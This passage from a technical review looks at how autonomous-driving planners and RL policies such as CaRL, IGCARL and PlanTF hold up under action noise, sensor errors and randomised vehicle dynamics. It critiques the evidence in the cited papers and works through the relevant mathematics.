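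In one scene with OU noise, Diffusion Planner drifts away from the lane centre for several seconds and then crosses into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stays in the middle of its lane in its own OU example. The noise results include only overall scores, so they do not show how many of PlanTF's lost points came from collisions and how many from leaving the road or a rougher ride.

The study also combines noise with unfamiliar streets, using 1,182 scenes from drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco. CaRL falls from 72.57 without noise to 68.63 under high OU noise, PDM-Closed from 48.07 to 40.93, and PlanTF from 34.00 to 23.07. Canevaro and colleagues conclude that the two difficulties compound each other. Their figures don't support this well, because every planner loses a smaller share of its score to noise here than in the original scenes (32 per cent instead of 49 for PlanTF).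 This may be partly because the scoring is looser in the new scenes, where a car can stray 3 metres beyond the drivable area before it counts as a violation, compared with 0.3 metres in the originals. Noise also cannot lower a planner's score in scenes where it is already zero.

These results also do not show that action-robust training works. None of the planners compared was trained under the PR-MDP or the NR-MDP, and only one used reinforcement learning. The comparison does not test rare, severe failures, such as a swerve at full steering lock.

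### What CaRL practised

CaRL's training involved random actions. Jaeger and colleagues built CaRL on an earlier planner, Roach, which draws its actions from a Beta distribution, a probability distribution with fixed upper and lower limits. During training, the random draws let the policy try actions it would otherwise miss. At test time, the developers replace these draws with the mean of the distribution. The randomness is therefore for exploration, which is a different purpose from the randomness that an optimal NR-MDP policy may need while driving.

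Exploration also gives the policy practice at correcting errors. A random draw may turn the wheels too far, and the policy then has to steer back from wherever the car ends up. CaRL's training algorithm, PPO, optimises the average result over these random actions, so a line that works only with perfect steering scores badly. For small errors with variance $\varsigma^2$, the average value of an action is roughly

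$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a+\varepsilon)\big]\approx Q(s,a)+\tfrac12\,\varsigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial a^2}.$$

The second derivative of $Q$ is negative at a peak, so noise in the action lowers the average $Q$, especially when the peak is sharp. If $Q$ falls by $100u^2$ when the action is off by $u$, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 lower $Q$ by 1 on average. Ordinary exploration therefore pushes a policy toward actions that tolerate some error, much as an NR adversary does.

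An NR adversary can keep pushing the car to one side, but exploration that draws each action independently seldom does. PPO can also narrow the action distribution during training, which leaves less noise for the policy to train on. A developer who expects persistent errors could explore with OU noise instead, as Tessler and colleagues did for their NR robots in 2019.

Canevaro and colleagues think exploration probably explains CaRL's resistance to noise. This explanation fits the results, but CaRL differs from the imitation planners in several other ways. It trained for hundreds of millions of simulated steps in which its own actions determined what happened next, and its reward resembles the test score. The reward is the share of the route completed at each step, reduced for lesser offences such as speeding, and a collision ends the run. The imitation planners were also trained to recover,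 on data that included artificially displaced cars, yet their scores dropped sharply. Training CaRL several times with different amounts of exploration noise would show how much the noise itself contributes. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating the causes to future work.

The two papers may use different amounts of training. Jaeger and colleagues report that CaRL scores 90.6 in reactive traffic after training on 500 million samples and 93.1 after a billion. Canevaro and colleagues report 93.12 without noise, so they probably tested the version trained on a billion samples.

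### Randomised vehicle dynamics

A heavy load, a worn tyre or a slow steering motor affects every command in much the same way for a whole journey. Independent exploration noise does little to prepare a policy for such lasting errors. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new values for the car's properties at the start of each training journey and keeps them fixed until it ends. For example, it might draw a mass between 1,400 and 2,000 kg, a steering offset of up to one degree either way and a delay of up to a tenth of a second.

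Delay shows why this matters. Suppose a policy learned on a simulated car without any delay, where the best response to an offset $y$ is to cancel all of it in one step. On a real car the measurement arrives one step late, so the offset follows

$$y_{t+1}=y_t-k\,y_{t-1},$$

where $k$ is the share of the offset that the policy corrects. With $k=1$, a car that starts one metre to the left has offsets of 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and 0 metres, and then the pattern repeats. It weaves from side to side indefinitely with no noise at all. With $k=0.5$ the offsets are 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25 and −0.25 metres, and the weaving dies away. The gentler policy also works without a delay, where it halves the offset at each step. A policy that trains on both cars therefore has a reason to correct more gently, but one that trains only on the first does not.

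The gentler policy performs somewhat worse on the car without a delay, and wider ranges increase this loss. Memory can reduce the loss, because a policy that remembers its recent commands and the car's responses can adjust to the car it is driving. If the steering has a constant offset, a policy that reacts only to the current position can't correct for it until the car is slightly off centre.

A simulator can only randomise what it models. nuPlan uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as two wheels that roll exactly where they point. This model has no mass or tyre grip to vary, but a developer could still vary steering delay, steering offset or the distance between the axles. CaRL's transfer to real cars is untested, and Jaeger and colleagues leave it to future work.

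### Sensor errors and the policy's gain

The remedies so far assume that the policy knows where the car is. When the sensors are noisy, the result depends on the policy's *gain*, the change in its action per unit change in its observation:

$$G=\frac{\|\pi(o+\delta)-\pi(o)\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

Here $o$ is the true observation and $\delta$ is the sensor error. If a policy changes its steering by 0.5 for every metre of lane offset, a sensor error of 10 centimetres changes the steering by 0.05. With ten times the gain, the same error would change the steering by 0.5, or half of full lock.

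Low gain reduces the effect of sensor errors but weakens the corrections that prevent drift. Let the car pick up a random sideways error of size $s$ at each step, and let the sensor misread its position by a random error of size $m$. If the policy corrects a share $k$ of the measured offset, the standard deviation of the true offset settles at

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+k^2m^2}{k(2-k)}}.$$

With good steering and a poor sensor ($s=5$ cm, $m=20$ cm), a policy that corrects the full measured offset strays by 20.6 cm, and one that corrects a fifth of it strays by 10.7 cm. With poor steering and a good sensor ($s=20$ cm, $m=5$ cm), the full correction again strays by 20.6 cm, but the one-fifth correction strays by 33.4 cm. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of error is larger before making a policy smoother.

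The usual way to lower the gain is to add a training penalty, such as $\lambda\,\|\pi(o)-\pi(o+\delta)\|^2$, for large changes in action when the observation changes slightly. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness counts relative to reward. If it is too high, the policy may respond too weakly to real changes. For example, a policy whose steering can change by at most 0.1 per 10 centimetres of offset needs a metre of offset to go from straight ahead (0) to full lock (1).

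IGCARL, the method in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, sets this weight automatically. It trains a policy to control a car's acceleration during a simulated left turn across traffic while an adversary alters the policy's observations. The average squared difference between the policy's actions for the true and altered observations should not exceed 0.01. The weight rises while this average is above the limit and falls while it is below. Because the limit applies to an average, individual actions can still change by more than 0.1.

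Random observation errors of size 0.05 changed IGCARL's actions by at most 0.15, a gain of up to 3. They occasionally changed DARRL's actions by more than 0.2, a gain above 4. IGCARL's developers conclude that DARRL's robustness to adversarial errors does not carry over well to random ones, but the evidence is thin, consisting of a few large shifts in one manoeuvre. The developers report no crash rate under random noise and suggest that such shifts may affect ride comfort more than safety.

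Another of their tests altered observations by up to 0.1, partly in the direction that changes the action fastest. IGCARL's actions shifted by less than 0.1, which was less than they had shifted under random errors half as large. The test used only five observations, which probably did not include the ones where the policy is most sensitive. To find a policy's highest gain, a developer has to check many situations, especially those where the policy is close to switching between braking and accelerating.

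A low gain does not guarantee safe driving either. A policy that always accelerates at the same rate has a gain of zero, yet it would drive into an oncoming car. In the five-observation test, TD3 was the smoothest of the ordinary policies, but it completed only 74 per cent of its turns with accurate observations and 5 per cent when an adversary altered the observations by up to 0.05. IGCARL completed 100 per cent and 87 per cent in the same conditions.

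Real perception errors can be correlated from one frame to the next. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (Xia, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves electricity by running smaller perception models, and running them less often, when the scene is easy. In the easiest scenes, the system analyses one frame in six at 20 frames a second and predicts the positions of other vehicles for the frames it skips. If the car ahead unexpectedly brakes at 5 m/s² just after an analysed frame, the estimate of its speed can be wrong by 1.25 m/s before the next one. This error grows in one direction over several frames, so it is more like OU noise than white noise.

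Their decision policy learns with a different kind of penalty. In the target for the action value, it subtracts 0.4 times the squared difference between the action the policy would now choose in the next state and the action it took there before:

$$r+\gamma\Big[Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)-0.4\,\big(\pi(s')-a'\big)^2\Big].$$

This discourages the policy from relying on high value estimates for actions it has rarely tried. It does not directly limit the gain, because the formula has no term that compares the actions for two similar observations.

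In simulation, a potential collision was less than four seconds away 2.13 per cent of the time with the penalty, compared with 3.45 per cent under an earlier method that restrains only the policy's updates. The average change in acceleration was also smaller, at 0.92 rather than 1.14 m/s². Xia and colleagues describe a slight loss of speed, but their table shows a slight gain, from 18.31 to 18.38 m/s. Since this comparison includes no runs with perfect perception, the policy may simply drive better in general. The penalty could not make up for very poor perception. Safety and stability deteriorated sharply when the researchers let accuracy fall further to save more energy.

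In *Integrated Decision and Control*, Guan, Ren and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of sensor noise on a real car driving through a real junction with simulated traffic and signals. They added white noise to the policy's inputs at seven levels, from none to a standard deviation of about 10 centimetres in the car's distance from its path, 30 centimetres in the positions of other vehicles and 8.4 degrees in their headings. The steering and the car's motion hardly changed up to the fourth level, which had half as much noise as the highest. Above that level, the steering angle varied more widely and the car's body swung. They attribute the swings to the sensitivity of the steering. They made only one left turn per level, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

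In a separate run, a person twice turned the steering wheel the wrong way and then returned control to the policy, which immediately corrected the car's direction. The policy had accurate observations and full control when it made the correction, so the run tests recovery from an action error but shows little about the policy's response to noisy sensors.

White sensor noise is also the easiest kind to filter out. Averaging four successive readings halves the noise but adds a delay of one and a half steps. For OU noise with $\theta=2$ at ten readings a second, the same average removes only about 12 per cent of the error, because the four readings are mostly wrong in the same direction. Averaging over a longer period would remove more, but the policy would then react to an older position of the car. A second sensor that does not share the error can help without this delay.
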